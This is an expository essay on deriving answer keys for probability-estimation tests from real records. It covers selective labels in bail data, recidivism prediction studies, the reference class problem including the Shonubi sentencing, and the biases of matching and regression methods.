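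A treatment or decision can also change the outcome. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri describe hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because they received more aggressive treatment. A model could wrongly learn from such data that asthma protects people. The death rate among these asthmatic patients would be a correct answer for an asthmatic patient who will receive that hospital's usual care, but a dangerous one for a patient the doctor is thinking of sending home. The scenario therefore has to include the treatment or decision that follows, and the records have to come from patients who were treated the same way.

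### When a decision hides the outcome

In bail cases, the judge's decision can hide the outcome the designer needs. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether he would have missed his hearing or committed another offence after release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and uses bail to explain it. Labels are the recorded outcomes, and they are selective because earlier human decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see.

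Matching on recorded features doesn't solve the problem if judges also used information that the records lack. Imagine 1,000 men who match the defendant on age, charge and earlier arrests. The judge can also see whether each man has a settled home, which nobody writes down. If all 1,000 were released, 10% of the 600 settled men and 35% of the 400 unsettled men would miss their hearings. That makes 60 + 140 = 200 men, or 20% of the group.

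The judge releases 540 of the settled men and 60 of the others. Of these 600, 54 + 21 = 75 miss their hearing, so the rate on record is 12.5%. A designer who used this rate would have a matching error of 7.5 percentage points, and would conclude that a judge must detain eight men to prevent one missed hearing, when the real number is five.

There are several ways to deal with the 400 detained men. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five, which would give these results in the invented example:

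| Treatment of the detained men | Assumption | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Judges' choices had nothing to do with risk | 12.5% |
| Give more weight to released men who resemble them | The records include everything that influenced release, and every man had some chance of it | 12.5% |
| Give them the rate of similar released men | Men with similar records behave similarly | 12.5% |
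| Count them all as attending | They would have come to court without being detained | 7.5% |
| Count them all as missing the hearing | Judges detained only men who would have missed it | 47.5% |

None of the methods finds the true 20%. Weighting and copying can't help because the detained and released men have identical records. The last two methods are unrealistic, but they give the lowest and highest possible rates, which Steging and Zbiegień suggest using as bounds.

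Steging and Zbiegień tested the methods on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as escape or death. A model trained on these outcomes as recorded would learn that the defendants judges trusted least were the most reliable. When they trained three types of statistical model to predict failure to appear, the predictions depended more on how they handled the unknown outcomes, whether detained defendants would have appeared if released, than on the type of model. Weighting the released defendants gave almost the same predictions as leaving the detained ones out. This doesn't show that leaving them out is safe, because judges usually see bail reports with much more information than the dataset contains.

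The simplest remedy is to say in the scenario that a judge has already released the man. The correct answer for him is then 12.5%. This changes the test slightly, because the reader now knows that a judge chose to release him, but it requires no assumption about the men in jail.

Another remedy relies on differences in leniency between judges. Suppose that a more lenient judge receives 1,000 similar men and releases all 600 settled ones and 300 of the others. Of these 900 men, 165 (60 settled and 105 others) miss their hearing, or 18.3%. Only 100 outcomes are hidden, so the rate for all 1,000 must be between 16.5% and 26.5%, a much narrower range than the stricter judge's 7.5% to 47.5%. The rise from 12.5% to 18.3% between the two judges also suggests that the stricter judge's records understate the risk. This assumes that both judges receive similar defendants, which is plausible where courts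 assign cases more or less at random.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate algorithms, in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The algorithm detains the riskiest of them until the share still free matches a stricter judge's release rate, and the evaluator then compares how many failed under each. The method doesn't need outcomes for anyone the most lenient judge detained, but it also can't supply correct answers for those people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges more formally, as an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects release but has no other effect on the outcome. Where this doesn't determine a single figure, the paper derives a range.

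Some researchers fill in missing outcomes by assuming that a case would have ended badly if several decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. However, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that stricter judges jailed additional defendants from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Detention by a strict judge is therefore weak evidence that a particular defendant would have failed to appear.

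A randomised trial can answer a narrower question. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure exactly how much the recommendations changed the judges' rate of correct decisions, even though many outcomes remain hidden. It can only give a range for how well the algorithm would have done alone. D'Amour met the same difficulty when advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the model approved and the officer had refused. The more often the model approves loans that officers refused, the wider the range for its score.

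### Keeping the real case and its own outcome

A designer can avoid matching by describing many real people and scoring each answer against what happened to that person.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces Folktexts, a software package that does this with the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey. The data covers about 3.2 million people, and the package can use 28 of the survey's features. Each question first identifies the population by saying that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018. It then lists facts such as age and sex in short bullet points and asks about something else in the same record. The package includes five ready-made tasks, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and travel time to work.

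In the income task, the model receives ten features of a person and predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on data from 160,000 people. They obtained probabilities both from the weight the model gave to each letter in a multiple-choice question and by asking the model for a number. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the wording of a question can affect a score. The probabilities from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points with multiple choice, but only 5 when it was asked for a number.

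Its Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.16. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so answering 37% for everyone would have scored 0.23, slightly better than the multiple-choice result. A conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million other people scored 0.13, which is a more realistic target for a test than zero.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used a similar design with people. They compared people's predictions of recidivism, or reoffending, with those of COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave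 sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

The participants answered a question about crime, but the key recorded arrests. Someone can reoffend without being caught, so a participant who correctly predicted an undetected crime would have lost a mark. Lin and colleagues asked about rearrest instead. They also replaced the yes-or-no answer with a 30-point probability scale and paid participants according to their Brier scores. In total, 645 people gave 32,250 responses about cases from four datasets, two of which used the LSI-R, another risk-assessment tool:

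| Source | Cases | Recorded outcome | Share with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Broward County, Florida | 1,000 | Any new arrest within two years | 48% |
| COMPAS, same defendants | 1,000 | New arrest for a violent crime within two years | 11% |
| LSI-R, a midwestern state | 311 | Any new arrest, followed for at least a year | 29% |
| LSI-R, a southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison, followed for at least a year | 9% |

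In Dressel and Farid's original experiment, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues gave this feedback to only some participants, chosen at random. Feedback made little difference when participants predicted any new arrest, with 64% accuracy with it and 62% without. For violent crime, accuracy was 83% with feedback and 60% without, although all participants had been told repeatedly how rare the outcome was. Participants overestimated the risk, and feedback gradually corrected this.

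COMPAS's predictions about violent crime were 89% accurate, but predicting no arrest for every defendant would have been equally accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In the southwestern data, some participants read descriptions with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The half of the cases they rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a statistical model fitted to the same data. The additional facts helped the statistical model rank people but hardly helped the participants.

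These descriptions are still much tidier than a judge's evidence. *Man and machine* notes that judges have to work from police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments, so results from short descriptions may not apply to judges. The recorded outcomes also come from people who were free to reoffend, so they suit questions about released people but not about everyone who comes before a judge.

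Newer studies have given language models material from similar records, but their results reveal less about accuracy. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) made 300 vignettes from the charges, earlier offences and ages of real defendants in the COMPAS data. It changed details such as the defendant's name and counted how often GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, changed its decision. The data includes rearrests, but the study measured consistency and did not use them as an answer key. A test that used them this way would have to allow for the possibility that a model had memorised such a well-known dataset.

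*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) compared a language model's predictions with whether real defendants reoffended. The predictions added nothing useful to the information already in the records. But none of the recorded features predicted reoffending well either, including criminal history, which usually does. Records like these are a poor test of judgment because even a skilled estimator can hardly do better than predicting the average rate for everyone.

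### A checklist for record sources

A source is worth using if it passes these checks, or if rewording the scenario would fix the failure:

- **Question:** The scenario asks what is or will be the case. If it asks what someone should do, it also needs the effects of each option and a stated ranking of the outcomes.
- **Outcome:** The records measure the event in the question over the same period. A key based on arrests needs a question about arrests.
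- **People:** Someone like the person in the scenario could have entered the records, and there is no strong reason to think that those missing had different outcomes.
- **Time and place:** The rate is stable across years and regions, or the scenario names the ones that the records cover.
- **Treatment:** The people in the records received the treatment or decision that the scenario describes.
- **Hidden outcomes:** The designer has calculated the rate twice, counting every hidden outcome first as a no and then as a yes. If the gap is larger than the differences the test is meant to detect, the designer should reject the source or limit the question to people whose outcomes are known.
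- **Useful features:** A simple statistical model using the recorded features predicts the outcome better than the average rate does.

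## Choosing the reference class

Suppose that a health survey passes all these checks. The designer still has to decide which of its respondents to count for the 58-year-old woman who is obese, has high blood pressure, exercises and rates her own health as good. In new invented figures, which replace the 30% used for her earlier, the survey shows:

| Reference class | Share with diabetes |
|---|---|
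| Women aged 55–64 | 15% |
| Those who are also obese with high blood pressure | 25% |
| Those who also exercise and report good health | 20% |

The woman belongs to all three groups, and each percentage is correct for its group, but the answer key can have only one figure. This is the reference class problem, in which one case belongs to many classes and the event has a different frequency in each. A larger survey would not solve it, because the three figures would differ even if the survey covered every woman in the country.

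### The narrowest class with enough data

The logician John Venn formulated the problem in 1866. In his best-known illustration, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and the question is what to advise an Englishman with consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". *Legal Probabilism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a common approach. Reichenbach's rule selects the third class for the 58-year-old and gives a key of 20%, provided that enough of the surveyed women belong to that class.

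The narrowest class, taken literally, would contain one person, since nobody else shares all of the woman's features. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, therefore adds that irrelevant features should not narrow the class. A feature is irrelevant if it has no correlation with the outcome, or if it only repeats what other features already show. The right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. If the scenario mentioned that the woman drives a red car, the designer could ignore the car. Evidence of relevance can come from the data or from experts, whose opinions Franklin wants others to be able to question. He also warns that two features may matter in combination when neither matters alone, so checking features one at a time can miss relevant ones.

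Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin repeats an old example in which Jones is a Texan philosopher, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and there is no information about Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of combining such figures unsolved. Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

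Designers who work from published tables are likely to run into this problem. Suppose a table covers 1,000 women aged 55–64, of whom 150 have diabetes. The table shows that 300 of the women are obese with high blood pressure, and 75 of these (25%) have diabetes, while 500 exercise and report good health, and 40 of these (8%) have diabetes. If 120 women belong to both groups, anywhere from 0 to 40 of them could have diabetes, a rate of 0% to 33%. Someone with the individual records could count the cases and find 24, which is 20%. This is a strong reason to prefer individual records to published averages.

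The problem also arises when probability is not defined as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every main interpretation of probability faces some version of it, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. In his view, the interpretations that escape it do so by giving no guidance about which probability to assign. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the related point that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts should constrain the belief.

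Hájek concluded that the probability of an event given some stated information is more basic than the probability of the event alone. On this view, "the probability that the woman has diabetes" is incomplete until someone adds what is known about her. Test designers can stipulate those facts, but courts can't, because they deal with real people.

### The problem in court

The standard legal example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. In December 1991 he flew from Nigeria to New York's JFK airport with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 balloons in his digestive tract. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had measured. According to *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the ruling on his second appeal, the trial judge first assumed he had carried the same amount on all eight trips, a total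 of 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The appeal court rejected the multiplication and sent the case back.

The judge then obtained the weights carried by 117 other Nigerians caught at JFK with swallowed heroin during the same period. A government expert had a computer pick seven of these weights at random, add them up and repeat the process 100,000 times. He estimated from the results that there was a 75% chance Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the earlier trips. The judge settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams for all eight trips and imposed 151 months again. The appeal court overturned this sentence too, because it required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried and the weights were evidence only of what the 117 others had carried.

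Shonubi was also a toll collector, and toll collectors presumably carry no heroin on average, but his day job was plainly not the relevant feature. The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, raised the more serious objection that smugglers might carry more as they gained experience, and that heavier loads might make them easier to catch. The people in the data could therefore have been more experienced than Shonubi was on his early trips. The judge replied that beginners practised by swallowing grapes and were themselves more likely to be caught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could test either theory properly, because the data did not include the number of earlier trips. If a relevant feature is missing from the records, no rule for choosing among the recorded classes can make up for it.

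The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo turned the difficulty into a general objection in 2007. They argued that nothing in the natural world makes one reference class the correct one, so a measure of the strength of evidence that depends on the class is arbitrary. In *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), Nance conceded that the problem is everywhere but denied that it rules out formal analysis. A witness can choose a class, and a court can use the analysis as a tool. Nance also denied that researchers had assumed each piece of evidence has a single correct class that could be found without judgment.

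*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) offers a way to make the choice less subjective. It treats the choice as model selection, the statistical task of deciding how complicated a model should be. A very broad class is like a model that is too simple and leaves out useful information, while a very narrow one is like a model that is too complicated and fits random variation as if it were a real pattern. Statisticians have several scores for balancing these two risks. A popular one, Akaike's Information Criterion, is twice the number of quantities the model estimates minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better.

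For the 58-year-old, suppose the survey includes 1,000 women in her age group who are obese and have high blood pressure, and 250 of them have diabetes. Treating them as one class requires a single estimate, 25%. If those who exercise and report good health are separated from the rest, two estimates are needed, 20% (80 of 400) for them and 28.3% (170 of 600) for the others. The split improves the fit part of the score by 9.1 and adds a penalty of 2 for the extra estimate, so the narrower class scores better. With 100 women and the same percentages, the fit improves by only 0.9, which is less than the penalty, so the broader class scores better.

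The woman is the same in both surveys, and only the amount of data differs. Using the broader class makes sense if the aim is the best available estimate, because 40 women are too few to show that their lower rate is more than chance. But if the scenario mentions exercise and good health, the correct answer is still the rate among women with those features, and the designer should describe the broader class's rate as a substitute for it.

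Cheng acknowledges that his method can only compare classes that someone has proposed. He thinks this is enough in court, where each side has a reason to attack the other's choice. A test designer usually works without an opponent and might compare a few convenient classes without considering a better one. Franklin accepts that Cheng's approach is workable but notes that the statistical literature has equally credible alternatives. One is cross-validation, which leaves out part of the data and checks how well the rest predicts it.

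### What the scenario can settle

Test designers can give Allen and Pardo a reply that Shonubi's judge could not: the designer chooses what the reader is told, so the text defines the reference class. The target is the frequency among cases that fit the text as written. Shonubi had a history that the records left out, any part of which might have mattered, whereas the invented woman has no history beyond the text. Nobody can later discover that her mother had diabetes or that she gave up smoking last year.

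This reply solves much of the problem. Suppose 30% of the women in the third class have a diabetic parent, and 34% of these women have diabetes, compared with 14% of the others. The rate for the whole class is 0.30 × 34% + 0.70 × 14% = 20%. A doctor with a real patient should ask about her parents, but 20% is the right answer to a scenario that doesn't mention them. If the designer added a diabetic parent to the text, the right answer would become 34%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted a proper reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that nobody could divide it further in a way that changed the frequency, but the designer only needs a class that matches what the reader knows.

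It also means the 15% and 25% in the first table are not competing answers to the full scenario. The test should penalise a reader who answers 25%, because that answer accounts for obesity and blood pressure but not for exercise and self-rated health.

However, the calculation with the parents worked only because the population was known. In it, 30% of the matching women had a diabetic parent, and averaging over all the matching women gave one figure. If the scenario does not identify a population, there is nothing to average over. The 58-year-old might live in the United States or Japan, in 1996 or 2026, and might be answering a telephone survey or sitting in a clinic. Suppose that 20% of the women who fit her description have diabetes in the American survey, 11% in another country and 32% among clinic patients. All three groups fit the text, so Allen and Pardo's objection applies again,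 this time to the choice of population. The same doubt applies to the pneumonia vignette that Morgan and colleagues used, because pneumonia may not be equally common among coughing, feverish 35-year-olds in a family doctor's office and in an emergency department, or in January and July.

Courts have faced a similar gap with DNA evidence, where the frequency of a genetic profile depends on the population and the culprit's population may be unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such cases. In *Darling v. State*, a Florida murder case, the expert gave separate frequencies for three ethnic groups, since the killer could have come from any of them. In *People v. Pizarro*, an analyst testified that about 1 in 250,000 unrelated Hispanic people would have the same profile. The California appeal court objected to figures for Hispanics or any other group because nobody knew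 the culprit's race. A test designer, unlike these courts, can write the missing fact into the scenario.

Readers may also infer more than the text contains. A scenario seldom reads like a random row from a survey, and people generally assume that a writer mentions details for a reason. If one doctor describes an obese 58-year-old woman to another and asks how likely she is to have diabetes, something about her probably prompted the question. A reader who infers this is thinking of women whom a doctor already suspects of having diabetes, and might sensibly answer 32%. Another reader might take "rates her own health as good" to mean that no doctor has ever diagnosed her with anything serious, and answer 8%. Both would lose marks against an answer key of 20%, though neither necessarily estimated the probability incorrectly for the group they had in mind.

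The designer can test for this by presenting the scenario in two versions, one of which adds that the woman was picked at random from the respondents to a named survey. If the answers to the two versions differ a lot, readers of the original were probably imagining a different population. If the answers hardly differ, readers of the original may already have had the right population in mind, or readers of the other version may have ignored the added sentence.

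### When defensible estimates disagree

After settling the text and the population, a designer still has to estimate the frequency. A designer with few exact matches may use a statistical model instead of a simple count, as Yamin and colleagues did. A model does not avoid the reference class problem, because fitting it involves deciding which people to treat as similar. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) examines whether machine learning inherits this problem from classical statistics.

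British family doctors use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, partly to decide who should take statins. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used cardiovascular risk prediction in English primary care to illustrate how uncertain such figures are. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that individual patients' predicted risks changed substantially once the model allowed for differences between general practices, which could affect treatment decisions for many patients. Riley, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, observes that most such models give a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty, and argues that this should change.

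A scenario can still have a correct answer when practices differ. If the text identifies the woman as a patient in England and gives no practice, the right answer is the average over English practices, just as it was the average over women with and without diabetic parents. It would be a mistake to take the key from one practice's records and present it as the answer for England. Models can also disagree without either being wrong. If one uses family history and the other does not, their estimates apply to different groups, and the scenario's key should use only the features the scenario gives.

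But models that use the same features and data can do about equally well overall and still give very different predictions for many of the same people. Machine-learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Comparing the models' average accuracy then gives no reason to prefer one model's answer for the 58-year-old.

In 2023 Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published Reconcile, a procedure that uses the disagreement between two models to improve them. Suppose both models look accurate, but for 100 women in the data, model A gives a 35% chance of diabetes and model B gives 15%. Whatever the true rate in this group, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more. The procedure treats these women as a new reference class and looks up their outcomes. If 18 of the 100 have diabetes, model A is 17 points too high, and lowering its predictions for the group to 18% improves its Brier score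 there by 0.17², or about 0.03. The procedure then looks for another large group on which the models disagree in the same direction. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the process must end.

When the procedure ends, the two models give nearly the same prediction for nearly everyone. Suppose that both start with a Brier score of 0.1 or better, and the designer wants to be 95% confident that they will agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of people. This would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 records, according to a rough calculation that ignores constant factors. The number of records needed does not grow with the number of features or the complexity of the models. A large national survey could provide that many records, but many hospital registries are too small.

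Reconcile would be useful to a designer who has two sets of model-based keys for thousands of scenarios, but it can't show that any single key is correct. The 58-year-old might be among the 5% on whom the models still disagree. Even if they agree about her, both may be wrong, since the procedure checks only the groups on which they differ. Reconcile also needs outcomes from the population in the scenario. If one model comes from American data and the other from Japanese data, each may be right about its own country, and the designer still has to decide where the woman lives.

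### Fixing the class and reporting the range

The most useful step is therefore to state the population in the scenario, as Cruz and colleagues did in Folktexts. The 58-year-old's scenario could begin by saying that she took part in a telephone health survey of American adults in a particular year. This makes her less like a character in a story, but it specifies the country, the date and how she came to be in the data.

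The designer should then choose the class before seeing any model's answers. Suppose one model answers 16% for the woman and another answers 24%. The first wins easily if the answer key is 15%, the second wins by the same margin if it is 25%, and they tie if it is 20%. A designer who knew the models' answers could find a respectable argument for a class that favors either model, for instance that self-rated health is too subjective to match on. Cheng describes litigants doing much the same, with each side offering a plausible class that suits its case. A dated record of the population, the years, the features and the rule for falling back on a broader class would prevent this, or at least make it visible.

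Some choices will remain arbitrary even then. The designer might match the woman with others aged 55–59 or 55–64, or use one survey year or combine three. If these choices give rates of 19%, 20% and 22%, and none is clearly better, the designer should publish the range of 19–22% and the figure used for scoring. The range should include only classes that use all the relevant features in the text. Including the 15% rate for all women aged 55–64 would make the answer key look more uncertain than it is.

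The range also shows which models an item can rank. Under squared error, the model whose answer is closer to the key scores better, so the ranking changes only if the key crosses the midpoint between the two answers. If two models answer 16% and 24%, the midpoint is 20%, which is inside the range of 19–22%, so the item cannot rank them. If they answer 16% and 30%, the midpoint is 23%, which is outside the range, so the model that answered 16% scores better whichever defensible class the designer uses.

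To check whether a whole test's ranking of two models depends on the choice of class, the designer can set every key to whichever end of its range favours the lower-scoring model, then recalculate the other model's lead. If that model still leads, the ranking does not depend on the choice. If the lead disappears, it may still be real, because the least favourable choice is unlikely to be the right one on every item, but the published ranking relies on decisions that another careful designer could have made differently.

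An item with a very wide range leaves many pairs of plausible answers unranked and should be dropped. The woman with no stated population had possible keys from 11% to 32%, which would leave the 16% and 30% answers unranked as well. Designers should set the maximum width in advance, based on how small a difference between models the test is meant to detect. Before dropping an item, they should try to narrow its range by adding the missing fact to the text. They should also report how many items they dropped and what kind, because wide ranges may be more common for unusual patients and places with poor records, and a test without those items will mostly measure judgment about ordinary cases.

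## Matching the scenario to records and scoring answers

After fixing the population and the features that count, the designer has to turn the records into a number. Most methods for doing this take a weighted average of recorded outcomes:

K = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

K is the answer key for one scenario. Each y is 1 if the event occurred in that record and 0 if it did not, and the weights w add up to 1. The methods differ in how they set the weights. *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference* (2022) expresses several of these methods as rules about distance. In exact matching, the distance between two cases is zero if all their features agree and infinite otherwise. Coarsened matching applies the same rule after rounding the features, and nearest-neighbour matching uses ordinary distances and picks the closest records.

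Statisticians developed most of these methods to compare treated with untreated patients, which only requires matches to be right on average over a large group. A test designer needs a good match for every scenario, so some of the reassuring results about matching don't apply.

### Exact and coarsened strata

A stratum is a set of records that agree on every matching variable. Exact matching gives each of the n records in the scenario's stratum a weight of 1/n and ignores the rest, so the key is the share of the stratum in which the event occurred. The method needs no assumption about how age or weight affects diabetes, but it needs enough records. Yamin and colleagues used the share of positive diagnoses in each stratum as the true probability and required at least 100 patients per stratum. The standard error, the typical gap due to chance between a sample's share and the true rate p, is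 √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 records, it is 4 percentage points when the true rate is 20%, and at most 5 for any true rate.

Every added detail divides the records further. Ten yes-or-no features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, or cells. If 250,000 records fell evenly across them, each cell would hold about 244. Twenty such features make 1,048,576 cells, about four for every record. Real records cluster, so a few common cells would hold thousands and most would hold none. *FLAME* (2017), a paper on a matching algorithm, states that the matches "simply do not exist" in data with many variables.

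The telephone survey that Yamin and colleagues used has 21 variables besides diabetes, some with as many as six levels, which combine into about 503 million cells. The scenario about the 58-year-old woman uses only six: sex, age (four groups), body mass (four categories), blood pressure, recent exercise and self-rated health (five levels). These combine into 640 cells, each of which would hold an average of 391 of the 250,000 records.

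In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) kept their strata large by using few conditions. They filtered datasets on health, pay and company finance by up to three randomly chosen conditions and asked language models to estimate an average or a rate in the remaining group, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. The benchmark contains 178 such figures, each with a standard error.

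Their procedure also discards any group whose figure is too close to the overall one. This makes the questions more interesting but biases the keys, because the filter keeps groups that differ only by chance along with those that really differ. One of the filter's conditions is that the difference must exceed one standard error, which about a third of groups with no real difference would meet by chance. Yamin and colleagues risk a similar bias because they chose heart cases to cover the range from 0% to 100% evenly. If few groups have a true rate near 90%, a group whose records show 90% probably has a somewhat lower true rate. A designer can avoid this bias by choosing items with one half of the records and calculating their keys from the other half.

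Coarsening lets more records match by grouping nearby values into bins, such as all ages from 55 to 64, before matching exactly. It assumes differences within a bin don't matter. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (Wan, 2026) points out that if they do, more data will not help. Suppose the diabetes rate rises by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age and the matched women average 60. The answer key is then 1.2 points too high for a woman of 58 and 2.4 points too low for a woman of 64, however many records are matched.

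Narrower bins reduce this error but soon leave too few records to match. Wan simulated 5,000 patients with seven matching variables. A common automatic rule gives 14 bins per variable for that sample size, which makes 105 million cells. Matching then lost so many patients that the estimates became unstable. Using three bins per variable made only 2,187 cells and kept more patients, but left larger differences within each cell. Wan prefers to match on each patient's estimated chance of receiving the treatment, because the remaining differences then tend to cancel between the two groups. This doesn't help with a single scenario, because there is no second group.

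A simpler remedy is to make the text as coarse as the bins. Yamin and colleagues describe a patient as being in the 50–64 age group, or as having a body-mass index in the obese range. If the scenario says only that the woman is between 55 and 64, the rate for the whole bin is the right answer, though the description then reads like a form.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour matching allows inexact matches. The designer defines a distance between cases, finds the M records closest to the scenario and averages their outcomes, sometimes giving closer records more weight. Uneven weights make the answer key noisier. If one record has a weight of 10% and 90 others have 1% each, the key is about as noisy as one based on 53 equally weighted records, where 53 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

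The method assumes that the event's frequency changes smoothly with the matching variables, and that the distance reflects what matters for the outcome. The second assumption can easily fail. Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, rescales the variables by their spread and correlation so that differences in age and body mass can be compared. But it ignores the outcome, so it could weight shoe size as heavily as blood pressure.

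Neighbours also get further away as the designer adds variables. Suppose that 250,000 records fall evenly over the full range of every variable. A box around the scenario that contains 100 of them has to cover the following share of each range:

| Continuous matching variables | Share of each variable's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 46% |

With ten variables and ages from 20 to 90, the "neighbours" of a 58-year-old would be anywhere from about 42 to 74.

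Abadie and Imbens showed in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2006) that the bias from inexact matches can shrink more slowly than the sampling error as the data grow. With N records and k continuous variables, the typical distance from a scenario to its nearest record shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). Halving that distance takes twice as many records with one variable, 16 times as many with four and 1,024 times as many with ten. Some of the error cancels because neighbours lie on different sides of the scenario. The remaining bias generally shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/k), so halving it still takes 32 times as many records with ten variables.

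This remaining bias has two sources, according to the formula that Abadie and Imbens derive. The first is that records are denser on one side of the scenario than on the other. Most of a very obese woman's neighbours are lighter than she is, so if diabetes becomes more common with weight, her key will tend to be too low. The second is curvature. If the rate climbs more and more steeply, her heavier neighbours raise the average by more than her lighter ones reduce it. The two can offset each other, but not reliably. Yes-or-no variables add nothing to the bias in very large samples, because the designer can search within each combination of their values, but in small samples inexact matches on them cause the same kind of error.

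*When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (Jin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for matching on up to three continuous variables. If every treated patient has many similar untreated patients, the average difference between the matched groups becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. With four variables this can fail, and with more than four the difference can become the larger error. Jin's result depends on positive and negative mismatches cancelling over many pairs. A test that only measured whether a model's estimates were too high on average would benefit from the same cancellation. But if the test squares each error, a perfect forecaster loses marks on every item with a wrong key, whether the key is too high or too low.

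A larger M reduces noise but increases bias. The single nearest record is the best match, but its outcome is 0 or 1, so a key based on it alone would also be 0 or 1. Researchers who estimate treatment effects can use few matches per patient because they average over many patients. With one continuous variable, Abadie and Imbens found that five matches per patient bring the variance within 10% of the best achievable. The key for a single scenario averages only over that scenario's neighbours, so it needs something like 100 of them. The bias grows because the added neighbours are less similar to the scenario. In *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (2025), the bias for two or more variables depends on M/N, the share of the records used. Going from one neighbour to 100 therefore increases that bias about as much as throwing away 99% of the records.

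A regression can remove part of the bias. *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (2019) describes a correction that Abadie and Imbens proposed in 2011, which uses a fitted model to adjust for the differences that remain after matching. The model only needs to be accurate for these small differences. For example, if the woman's neighbours average 60 years old, two years older than she is, and the rate rises by 0.6 points with each year of age, the designer subtracts 1.2 points.

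The designer also has to decide whether two scenarios may use the same record. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) notes that reusing records often reduces bias but makes the matches dependent on one another. Reuse is usually better for a test because each scenario then gets its closest records. However, ten scenarios about similar women may share most of their matched records. Their answer keys will then tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the ten items will provide much less evidence than ten items with separate records.

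### Regressions and Bayesian networks

A regression uses every record, even those of people unlike the woman, by assuming a formula for how the features affect the outcome. A linear regression's estimate is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, though some weights may be negative. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, does not produce an exact weighted average. With one coefficient per feature plus an intercept, either model has to estimate only 22 numbers for 21 features, instead of the rates in 503 million cells. But if exercise protects obese women more than slim ones and the model has no term for this difference, its estimates will be wrong for both groups, and more records won't correct them.

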